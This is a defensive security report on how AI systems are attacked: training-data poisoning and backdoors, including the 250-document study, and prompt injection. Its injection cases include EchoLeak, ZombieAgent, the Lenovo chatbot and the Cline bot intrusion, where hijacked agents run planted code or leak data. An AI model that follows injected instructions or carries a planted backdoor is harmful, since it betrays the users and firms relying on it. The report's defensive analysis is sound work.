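- send a file that contains code, or that triggers a fault in the program that reads it;
- break into the place where the firm keeps its data;
- supply false examples that change what the model learns, without getting into any machine.

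Each needs its own defence. A login on the storage account, for example, does nothing about a contractor who enters false labels.

### Files that attack the program reading them

Some datasets come with a loading script, a program that downloads the data and arranges it for training. Anyone who runs the script trusts its author as much as the author of a software package. Hugging Face's Datasets library dropped support for these scripts in version 4.0, in 2025, but older installations can still run them. Datasets in plain formats such as CSV or Parquet don't need a script.

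Ordinary documents can be dangerous too. Before the firm can add a manual to its document store, a parser has to extract the text and tables from a PDF or similar file. These formats are complicated, and a bug in the parser can let an attacker take over the server.

RAGFlow, an open-source program that searches documents and passes the relevant passages to a model, can use a separate parser called MinerU, which returns its results in a ZIP archive. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24770* (2026) explains that RAGFlow 0.23.1, and possibly earlier versions, unpacked the archive without checking the file names inside. A file name can point to a different folder, so a malicious archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the server and lead to remote code execution. *CVE-2026-24770* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw 9.8 out of 10. A day after publication, CISA recorded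 that a proof of concept existed.

The malicious archive has to come from the address that RAGFlow uses for MinerU, so an attacker needs to control that server or make RAGFlow use a different one. A firm that runs MinerU on a private network and lets only administrators change the address probably faces less risk than the score indicates. A firm that uses an outside parsing service depends on that service's security. MITRE identifies the fix by a code change, not a version number, so administrators have to confirm that their release includes it. Microsoft has described a real intrusion involving a RAGFlow server.

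The usual defence is to parse documents in isolation, under the same restrictions as an outside model being tested, and to let the parser write to only one folder. The firm then copies out plain text. In this case, isolating MinerU alone would not have helped because the fault was in the program that unpacked its results, so that program needs isolation too.

### Data stores open to strangers

In September 2023, Wiz reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a storage link so that others could download image recognition models. The link gave access to the whole storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords and private messages. It also let anyone change or delete files, so a stranger could have tampered with the models that others downloaded. Microsoft revoked the link and said no customer data was exposed.

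This kind of link works like an API key, because whoever has it gets the permissions its creator chose. A safer link gives read-only access to one folder and expires after a few days. People who need the data for longer have to ask for a new link, which is a nuisance but shows the firm who still uses the data.

Even read-only access to data can be enough for an intruder who finds keys in it, as in the November 2025 attack that HotHardware describes. The firm should search its datasets for keys and passwords, as it does its code. Trend Micro found a related problem with exposed registries, though its survey covered container images and models, not training data.

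Vector databases need the same attention. They store passages from documents as lists of numbers that represent the passages' meaning, so that an application can search by topic. Some require no login unless the owner sets one. If strangers can reach the appliance firm's database, they could read resolved customer cases, add a false return policy that the agent then quotes to customers, or add instructions for the agent. The outside scan that finds open inference servers should cover these databases too.

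### Buying part of a dataset

An attacker can also alter a dataset without breaking into anything. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each image, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses. Anyone who trains on it downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the list was published.

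Some of those websites' owners stop paying for their domain names. Whoever buys a lapsed domain decides what the old image addresses return. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this split-view poisoning, because the people who made the list saw different content from the people who use it later. The researchers also measured how much of each dataset was hosted on domains that were for sale.

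| Dataset | Released | Images | On lapsed domains | For sale for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |

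An attacker could have spent $60 on lapsed domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. Older lists tend to have more lapsed domains, but new lists can have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

To find out whether such small shares matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They replaced only images on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000, and left the captions unchanged because a domain's new owner can't edit them. The trained model misidentified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a similar test, over 90% of attempts made an image generator's safety filter treat a chosen picture as indecent.

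People were still downloading these lists. The researchers bought some of the domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted at least 29 downloads of CC-3M a month and 10 of LAION-400M.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. In CC-3M, the only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements. But in LAION-400M, more than four million domains had at least one changed image, and the researchers inspected only a few thousand, so they could have missed a small attack.

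Wikipedia has a similar weakness, because many developers train models on the copies it publishes twice a month. Articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit one shortly before it is copied. Even if editors soon undo the change, it stays in the published copy. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, though they say editing limits and bans would probably prevent an attack on that scale. Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply editors' corrections before releasing it. The researchers estimate that this would remove about four-fifths of the vandalism that would otherwise get through.

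For lists of image addresses, the best defence is a checksum for every image. Six datasets added checksums after the researchers warned their maintainers, and a popular download tool added an option to check them. However, websites often resize or recompress their images, which changes the checksum. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a strict check would have discarded over 60% of them. A looser check that allows small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design an image to pass it.

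### The 250-document study

Poisoned text can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which seemed impractical for large models because they train on so much text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish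 after the trigger.

The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training data. To poison 0.1% of that data, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

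Other experiments gave similar results. The researchers trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success against Llama, and the model still behaved normally without the trigger.

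However, this does not show that 250 web pages could give an attacker control of a commercial model. The largest model tested was small by current standards, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive later safety training. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison.

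The finding is more worrying for a firm that fine-tunes on its customers' messages, since one person can easily send 250 messages in a month. But the researchers' attacker wrote both the request and the answer. A customer writes only one side of a support conversation, so they would have to get the agent to give the answer they wanted, and the firm would have to keep that conversation for training. A contractor who edits or approves answers could get such an answer into the training data much more easily.

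### Whether poisoning counts as initial access

ATLAS files the same false examples under different tactics, depending on what the attacker does with them.

| What the attacker does | Tactic in ATLAS |
|---|---|
| Publishes a poisoned dataset | Resource development |
| Gets malware or false examples into data that the victim obtains from a supplier | Initial access |
| Exploits a parser that outsiders can reach, or uses a stolen login to open a data store | Initial access |
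| Alters training data to change a model's behaviour | Persistence |

Persistence means keeping a foothold. The term suits an intruder who is already in the training system and leaves a backdoor in the model, because changing the passwords won't remove the backdoor. It is less apt if the attacker never had a foothold.

The argument for always counting poisoning as initial access is that a backdoor can work much like a stolen password. If a trigger phrase makes the support agent approve any refund, the attacker can use it whenever they like, and the firm never meant to give them that power. Leaving poisoning out could also mean nobody checks the data, because the security team thinks it is the machine learning team's job.

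Most poisoning doesn't give the attacker access to the system. A model that misidentifies a picture or repeats a false claim does harm, but it doesn't let the attacker read files, run programs or send commands. If every false statement in a training set counted as an intrusion, any web page with a mistake could be one. MITRE notes that attackers sometimes need further access before they can use a compromised supply chain.

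The known cases mostly support this narrower view. A July 2026 memo from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) lists four prominent "real-world" examples. Two were research, one on the Wikipedia and LAION attacks and the other on doses of the drug warfarin. The others were Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to write offensive messages in 2016, and the Pravda network, which spreads pro-Russian claims. Both affected what models wrote, but neither is known to have given anyone access to a system.

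A sensible rule is to count poisoning as initial access only if the attacker can later reach the model and use the planted behaviour to do something the firm doesn't allow. The refund backdoor would count, but the gibberish one would not. The firm should guard against both, but the refund backdoor would need a different response, because the firm would have to disconnect the tool and look for misuse.

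### Labelling firms and other data suppliers

Attackers can steal a labelling contractor's login to the firm's systems, and MITRE warns that they can also change the labels. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor that supplies fine-tuning data, but note that researchers have studied this route less than the poisoning of public web pages.

Contractors should upload their work to a separate folder and have no access to the rest of the training data. The firm can also mix in examples whose correct labels it already knows, and have a second person label a sample. These checks are good at finding careless work but less likely to find a small number of deliberate changes, especially in a large dataset. For example, if someone adds 250 poisoned examples to a large dataset, a reviewer who checks 200 examples at random could miss them all, even if the reviewer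 would recognise a poisoned example on seeing it.

| Training examples | Chance of seeing a poisoned one | Examples to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 92% | About 240 |
| 200,000 | 22% | About 2,400 |
| 2,000,000 | 2.5% | About 24,000 |

Checking each labeller's work separately is much more efficient. If one person labelled 2,000 examples and poisoned 250 of them, checking 24 of that person's examples at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one poisoned example. This works less well if the attacker spreads the changes across many stolen accounts or the changes look like honest mistakes.

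NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. That gives the appliance firm someone to hold responsible, but a supplier can honestly certify data without knowing that an attacker has poisoned it. It is more useful to ask how the supplier collects its data, who can change it and how soon the supplier would report a breach. The same questions apply to the developer of a base model, since the firm can't inspect the model's training data.

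### Checks before each training run

The firm should record and compare checksums for its data files, as it does for model files. A matching checksum can't show that the data was sound to begin with.

Provenance records list where each example came from, who labelled it and any later changes. The NSA guidance recommends a signed record that people can add to but not rewrite, and recommends stopping a training run if the record fails its check. If a labeller's account is found to have been stolen, the firm can use the records to find every example that came from it, remove them and retrain. Keeping such records for every example takes storage and discipline, so a small firm might start by recording the source and date of each batch.

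Separate write permissions keep one stolen account from changing everything. Contractors and the support application can add data to an incoming folder, a reviewer moves approved data to a second folder, and the training job can only read from there. An attacker who takes over the reviewer's account can still move bad data into the second folder, so large or unusual batches should require a second person's approval.

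Two other recommendations in the guidance are less reliable against backdoors. One is to add clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that even a hundredfold increase made little difference. The other is to treat sudden, dramatic changes in a model's performance as more likely to indicate an attack than gradual ones. This may help catch crude tampering, but not a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

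The firm should also start each month's fine-tuning from the approved base model, not last month's version, so that a backdoor does not carry over. It will then have to retrain on any older conversations it still wants the model to learn from, which takes more computing time and could bring the backdoor back if those conversations include the poisoned examples.

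## Limiting prompt injection as a way in

An attacker can send an email to the appliance firm's support address telling the AI support agent to approve a false refund. If the agent obeys, the attacker has used the refund tool without a password, a stolen key, a software flaw or poisoned training data.

The firm can't stop accepting messages from strangers, and nobody has yet built a model that is certain to ignore malicious instructions in them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved. But the firm controls what the agent can do after reading a stranger's message, and that largely determines how much an attacker can gain.

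### Why a model confuses content with instructions

A language model receives the firm's instructions, the customer's message, any retrieved passages and any tool results as one sequence of tokens. Special markers separate these parts, and developers train the model to give the firm's instructions more weight than the rest. But the markers are part of the same input, so the separation depends on the model's learned tendency to respect them. That tendency is strong, but unusual wording can sometimes overcome it.

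Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and badly written programs ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because the same process interprets everything they receive.

Completely separating instructions from data would also make agents less useful. If a stranger emails the firm to cancel an order, the agent is supposed to act on the request. It should follow the steps in a stored manual for diagnosing a faulty dishwasher. Whether the agent should obey a sentence depends on who wrote it and what that person is allowed to ask for, and the agent often can't determine either from the text alone.

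Prompt injection is direct when the attacker sends the instructions to the model themselves, as with MathGPT. It is indirect when the instructions are in content that the model reads for someone else, such as an email or a web page. That person may never see the instructions. MITRE's list of ways to hide them includes using tiny letters, matching the text colour to the background, and placing them in images or file metadata.

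Prompt injection gives an attacker a way in when the agent can reach something the attacker can't, such as private files or a refund tool. An injection that only makes a chatbot write a rude poem gives no access. To steal data, the attacker also needs a channel to send it out, such as an email tool or an image that the application downloads from the attacker's server. A refund needs no such channel because the payment goes to the attacker.

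### Four demonstrations by researchers

MITRE classes the next four cases as exercises, meaning that researchers carried them out to show what was possible.

In EchoLeak, a 2025 attack, researchers at Aim Security sent an email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and files. The user didn't have to open the email. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email as background and followed the instructions in it to collect private information and put it in the web address of an image. The user's application then fetched the image automatically, which sent the information out.

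Microsoft had defences against each part of this attack. The researchers wrote the instructions as ordinary business text to avoid the company's injection filter, and sent the image request through a Microsoft Teams service that the application's rules allowed. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, and MITRE records no evidence that attackers used it.

A later demonstration, ZombieAgent, worked in a similar way against ChatGPT. Researchers at Radware hid instructions in an email to a Gmail account the user had connected. OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from building web addresses that could carry stolen data, but the researchers got around this with addresses they had prepared in advance. They also planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory so it would keep collecting information in later conversations, and showed that a hijacked agent could email the same instructions to the user's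 contacts.

Researchers at Cybernews used Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, to obtain a support employee's session cookie. They asked an innocent-looking question about a laptop and told Lena to format the answer as a web page containing code. The chat system saved the answer. When the researchers then asked for a human, the employee's browser displayed the conversation, ran the code and sent them the cookie. With a valid cookie, an attacker might have been able to open the support platform as that employee. Lenovo acknowledged the problem and said it had taken corrective action.

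Microsoft's security researchers used prompt injection to get remote code execution on a machine running an agent built with Semantic Kernel, the company's agent framework. One of the framework's search tools ran part of each search request as Python code, and the researchers typed a request that made the model copy their text into that part. Microsoft has fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-26030.

The last two cases can be fixed with ordinary security measures. A web page should display a model's answer as text and never run it as code, and a tool should check values from a model as strictly as input from an unknown user. Both fixes work even if the attacker fully controls the model's output. EchoLeak is harder to prevent because Copilot is meant to search mail and answer questions about it.

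### The Cline intrusion

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its maintainers set up a bot, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the bot could run commands on the build machine. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to giving every GitHub user a command line.

The bot's GitHub permissions let it read the code but not change it. However, it shared a cache (saved files that speed up later builds) with the job that published a test version every night. An attacker who controlled the bot could put altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and copy that job's publishing tokens.

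The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes more than five weeks of unanswered messages, followed by public disclosure on 9 February. Khan had tested the injection only on a public copy of the project, where Claude ran the planted code in every attempt.

On 28 January someone else used the method on the real project. Bargury recovered the deleted report from a public archive of GitHub activity (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). An unknown account had filed it with instructions in the title for the bot to install a supposed helper program. The account closed the report about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". Khan noticed suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February.

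Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes of Khan's public post and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that stolen credentials still worked, and Khan passed this on. Cline replied that it had revoked them all, relying on a management page that did not list the exposed token. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate agent. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

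The injection attempt and the tampered release both happened, but the link between them is less certain. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. Bargury attributes the theft and the release to the same account with high confidence. Khan more cautiously calls the bot "the most obvious path". The timing makes that path likely, but the files that the planted code would have downloaded are gone.

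Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug hunter, since the release did no direct damage and the same account had tested a New Relic repository that invited testing. Cline had not invited testing, so this was still an intrusion. The intruder could just as easily have delivered malware to everyone who installed the program during those eight hours.

Microsoft researchers later found a related weakness in the Claude software that such bots use on GitHub. The software removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool had no such protection and could reveal the bot's API key. Microsoft reported the weakness on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked it on 5 May. A project with a similar bot therefore has to check every tool the bot can use, including those that only read files.

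### Blind injection on Wiz's decoys

Wiz reports that attackers tried prompt injection on decoys running LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, a tool for connecting online services. The attackers could not see the agent's answer, so they tried to make the agent run a command that contacted an address they controlled, which would let them know the command had run. Wiz calls this blind prompt injection. In the successful sessions, the attackers then installed a cryptocurrency miner.

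Wiz recorded which programs ran on the decoys but did not capture the prompts, so it reconstructed a likely prompt from those records and from published attack guides. The records are good evidence that outsiders ran commands, but weaker evidence that they did so through an injected prompt, because an attacker who exploited an ordinary software flaw or an open management page might leave similar traces.

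This and the attempt on Cline suggest that attackers use prompt injection to get into systems, but give little indication of how often. MITRE grades indirect injection only as "demonstrated", but the attempt on Cline supports grading it as "realized".

### Whether this is a new kind of entry

ATLAS divides these attacks into initial access, when someone plants the text, and execution, when the model follows it. Weeks can pass between the two, since a malicious email may sit in a mailbox until someone asks the agent a question that retrieves it. During that time, a defender can still find and delete the email.

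The division fits some cases badly. MITRE's record of the Semantic Kernel case ends with code running on the host but contains no initial access step, because the researchers used a chat window that was open to them. An analyst who counted only the steps labelled initial access would miss this complete takeover of a machine. MITRE also writes that prompt injection can be "an initial access vector to the LLM".

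Others argue that agents have created a new kind of entry. Zenity, which contributed several techniques to ATLAS, describes web pages designed to mislead browsing agents as a class of attack that traditional security models don't cover. Those models are designed for actions started by a person, so their controls may not inspect what an agent does by itself. Zenity sells products to fill this gap, but EchoLeak shows that it exists, because every step of that attack used access the user legitimately had.

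The Cline case supports the opposite view. Khan and Cline both say that none of the individual techniques was new. According to Bargury, the same account had tried to hide commands in a branch name at New Relic the day before the attempt on Cline, much as attackers did to Ultralytics. The attacker apparently treated putting instructions for a model in a title as a version of the same trick.

Branch-name flaws and prompt injection differ mainly in how a defender can respond. A programmer can fix a branch-name flaw completely by keeping the name out of the command, but no such fix exists for the model, so the defender has to restrict what can happen after it reads the injected text. ATLAS's labels work well for recording an incident if the record includes both steps. When planning defences, it is safer to treat the text, the agent and its tools as one way in, so that the teams responsible for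 the mailbox and the agent don't each leave the defence to the other.

### Current success rates

Model developers now publish how often injections succeed in their own tests. These rates vary widely with the model, the task and any safeguards around the model, such as filters.

| Model | Reported in | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, one try, no added safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
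| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Browser, per try, no added safeguards | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Browser, per try, with safeguards | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 | August 2026 | Indirect attacks | 2.94% to 3.77% | TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) |
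| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* |

OpenAI reports the share of attacks that fail, so the last figure, 2.87%, is 100% minus the 97.13% that Cross gives. Direct attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded only 0.01% of the time. A firm whose agent reads emails or web pages should therefore ignore the direct score, which makes the model look much safer.

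Readers can't use the table to rank the developers, because their tests differ. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only attacks that OpenAI already knew about, and only through one kind of connection. Anthropic has tested its browser agent with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques. Even Anthropic's figures depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but failed more than one time in six with a graphical interface.

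Opus 5's zero is impressive but doesn't prove immunity. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, about 2% of those situations could still be vulnerable. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Human attackers can find methods that a fixed list of attacks leaves out. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public competition on indirect injection run by Gray Swan. In another public challenge, all 6,000 injection attempts failed. Willison (2026), in *26th June 2026*, takes this as a sign that training models to resist injection has made attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

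### What happens when attackers keep trying

Sending another email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can try many times, and a small chance of success per try can become a large one overall. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 10% for 10 tries, 63% for 100, and 99% for 460.

Real tries are not independent, and published results show how far off this formula can be. The single-try rates below come from VentureBeat's report on Opus 4.6 and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The third column gives the formula's results for those rates.

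| Model and number of tries | Success on one try | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 10 tries | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, 100 tries | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, 200 tries | 17.8% | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are lower because some combinations of task and attack work often and others hardly ever. In an extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that one agent in a hundred always obeys the injected instructions and the rest never do. A hundred tries against one of the resistant agents would then all fail.

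An attacker can learn from each failed injection and reword the next, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. They can also practise on their own account with the same model, where the victim can't see the attempts, and send only the version that works. Many firms use the same few models, so one successful message may work against several firms.

The appliance firm therefore can't estimate its own chance of an intrusion from a per-try figure, though it can use the figure to compare models under the same test. It should design the agent on the assumption that a persistent attacker will eventually get the agent to obey an injected instruction.

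### Trained resistance and filters

Choosing a resistant model takes the least work, because the developer has already done the training. In the browser test without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against the newer Opus 4.8. The firm may have to pay more per request for a stronger model. The firm's own open-weight model needs a separate test, because these results don't cover it and fine-tuning on support conversations may have weakened whatever resistance it had.

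Filters check text before the model reads it, or check the model's actions before they take effect. Their measured benefit ranges from very large to modest. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%, but they reduced the rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 tries only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The two tests used different models, interfaces and numbers of tries, so a firm can't assume that its own filter will match the better result.

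A filter also adds some delay and expense to each request, and it will sometimes block honest customers. For example, a customer might forward a scam email that contains an injection to ask whether the email is genuine. A stricter filter stops more attacks but also blocks more of these messages. Attackers can also avoid a filter by writing instructions that look like normal business, as EchoLeak showed.

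Turning off extended reasoning in Opus 4.8 reduced the remaining 0.5% to zero in the browser test. This would probably make the agent worse at difficult tasks, so the setting is better suited to routine browsing.

### Human approval

Asking a person to approve an action works even if the injection completely succeeds, provided the person understands the request. The main drawback is the time it takes. If the support agent proposes 400 refunds a day and an employee needs 45 seconds to check each one, the checks take five hours a day. If the firm requires approval only for refunds above $100, and a tenth are that large, they take half an hour.

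An attacker who discovers the limit can request many $99 refunds, so the firm also needs a limit on each customer's total refunds. Employees may start approving requests without reading them if nearly all are genuine.

A request for approval can mislead the approver. In one demonstration that MITRE records, a hijacked coding agent had to ask its user before running a command. This step might have stopped the attack, but the researchers had encoded the command, so the user could not easily see what it did. The approval screen should show the exact details of the action, such as the amount, the order and the receiving account. The application should take these details from its own records, because the model's summary might repeat what the attacker wanted the approver to believe.

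### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

A more dependable approach is to design the system so that untrusted text can't trigger a dangerous action. One simple version blocks sensitive tools whenever the model has read untrusted content. The agent can summarise a web page but can't send an email in the same step.

Attackers can get around a block on tools that ends too early. Researchers at SafeBreach put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation, which Google's Gemini assistant read when the user asked about upcoming events. The instructions took effect only after the user's next reply, even if it was just "Thanks". The researchers used this method to make Gemini delete calendar events and control devices in a connected home. The block therefore has to last as long as the untrusted text stays in the conversation or in the agent's memory, so a useful tool may be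 unavailable for much of a long conversation.

CaMeL, a design that researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, keeps the tools available but sets the plan before reading any untrusted content. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts values from it, such as a date or a price. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

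Suppose an employee of the appliance firm asks the agent to send a supplier's quote to a colleague. The program sets the colleague's address before either model reads the quote, so hidden text in the quote can't add another recipient. If the employee instead asks the agent to reply to whatever address the quote gives, the software has a record that the address came from an outsider and can request approval.

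This protection makes the agent somewhat less capable. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with injections, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Some tasks fail because the agent can't know the right steps until it has read the content. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. An attacker can still make the second model report false values, such as a wrong price.

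CaMeL also trusts the person who makes the request. This suits an assistant for employees, but not a public support chat, where that person may be the attacker. There the firm has to rely on permissions. MITRE recommends giving an agent's tools only the permissions of the user it is serving, so that a customer who takes over the agent can't do anything they couldn't already do.

### Redesigning the support agent

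The appliance firm can apply this by not letting the model make decisions about identity or money. The order tool should get the customer's account from the login, not from anything the model writes, so that a hijacked agent could look up only that customer's orders. Before the firm pays a refund, ordinary code should check that the order exists, that it has not already been refunded, and that the money will go back to the original card. The attacker could still get an undeserved refund on their own purchase, but not on anyone else's.

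Email needs tighter limits because anyone can forge a sender's address. The agent can draft a reply or send a link to the login page, but it can't issue refunds or share order details until the customer has logged in. Some customers will find this annoying, and a few will call instead, which adds to the staff's work.

If the firm files resolved cases in the document store exactly as customers wrote them, an attacker's instruction can reach the agent months later, while it is helping another customer. Staff could instead write a short summary of each useful case and store only that. This takes time, so the firm might keep only the cases that the manuals don't cover. A model could write the summaries more cheaply, but it might copy the instruction into them.

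The firm should also close channels that could carry data out. The chat window should not load images from outside addresses, and the agent should link only to the firm's own pages. An approved service can pass requests on to other addresses, as Teams did in EchoLeak, so the firm has to check each one for this. Employees' screens should display the agent's answers as plain text, which would have stopped the attack on Lenovo's chatbot.

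Bots that help the firm's developers need the same precautions. After the intrusion, Cline removed its bot and decided that any replacement would have read-only access and no command line. Khan recommends that jobs with publishing tokens never load a shared cache. Builds then take a few minutes longer, but keeping strangers' text from affecting a release is worth the delay.

Testers should try injections through every source the agent reads, including images and attachments, and repeat them whenever the model changes. They should also replace the model with a script that requests the most harmful tool calls the agent could make, such as a refund to a new card or a search of another customer's orders. This second test doesn't depend on finding an injection that works. If the application blocks every request, even a perfect injection can't cause those actions. Any request that succeeds needs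 a tighter permission or a person's approval.

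## Detecting an intrusion and tracing how it began

If an attacker gets past these defences, the appliance firm will probably notice an effect first, such as an odd refund or a large bill, and then have to work out how the attacker got in. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe three intrusions that Microsoft investigated in this way. Microsoft had better evidence than many firms would, because monitoring software had recorded which programs ran on the affected machines and what started them. But the records showed what the intruders did much more clearly than how they got in.

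### A gateway that ran a stranger's commands

A gateway passes requests to model providers, so it rarely needs to start other programs. In the first case, Microsoft recorded a LiteLLM process starting short Python scripts and shells, which are programs that run typed commands. One script read the gateway's environment variables, the settings a program receives at startup, which often include keys. It picked out values with names such as "token" or "password" and tried three tools in turn to send them out, so it could still succeed if one was missing or blocked.

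The settings included the address and password of the gateway's database. Another script used these to copy the tables that hold model settings and the keys LiteLLM issues to its users. The intruder also installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised programs as system services, and added an SSH key to a service account so they could log in again.

Microsoft inferred from these records how the intruder got in. Gund and Maniath say with high confidence that the intruder "likely" exploited the exposed gateway, and the activity fits an attack combining the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws. But they describe no web request that would confirm this, and at least two other routes could have left similar records. Anyone with a valid LiteLLM key could have exploited the LiteLLM flaw without the Starlette one, and a tampered LiteLLM package could also have started programs from inside the gateway. The gateway's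 owner could check for the first in a request log, if one existed, and for the second by comparing the installed package with its published checksum.

### A document server that stole newly entered keys

The second case involved RAGFlow, the document search program. Several days before any of the intruder's code ran, the server fetched an address that an outsider had supplied. The address belonged to a service that testers use to check whether a server will contact external addresses. The fetch started no new program, so a monitor that watched only for shells would have missed this probe.

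Later, an intruder ran code inside the RAGFlow container. The code added a hook, or extra code, to the function that saves model settings. Whenever someone entered a model provider's key, the hook sent a copy to the intruder. The intruder's code also changed RAGFlow's startup files so that the hook would load with the service. Microsoft saw no cryptocurrency miner, so the owner would not have noticed the heavy processor use that often reveals one.

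Gund and Maniath have high confidence that the intruder got in through the exposed application, but low confidence about which flaw the intruder used. The vulnerable functions all run inside the same server process, so the monitoring software could not show which one had let the intruder in. They list four published flaws that might have allowed the intrusion, including the one in how RAGFlow unpacks MinerU's archives. Two of the four require an account, and a fifth flaw might have given the intruder one. Without knowing which flaw was used, the owner would have to install a release that fixes all of them and take the server off the internet.

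The link between the probe and the later attack is also uncertain. The probe used shared scanning infrastructure, while the hook sent the keys to a separate server, so two unrelated people could have been responsible. The probe still warranted an alert, because it showed that the targeted server would fetch addresses at a stranger's request.

### A workflow tool that ran an intruder's workflow

Kestra runs workflows, sequences of automated tasks in which users can include shell commands. In the third case, Microsoft's records show Kestra starting two shell sessions close together. In the second session, the intruder used the Docker socket, a connection through which programs control Docker, to list the other containers and read their environment variables. This could expose the keys of programs unrelated to Kestra.

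The intruder also installed a miner under a different name. A later workflow downloaded a script, ran it without saving it as a file, and put the information it collected in Kestra's own data store. An investigator who searched the disk for suspicious files might have missed both the script and the collected data.
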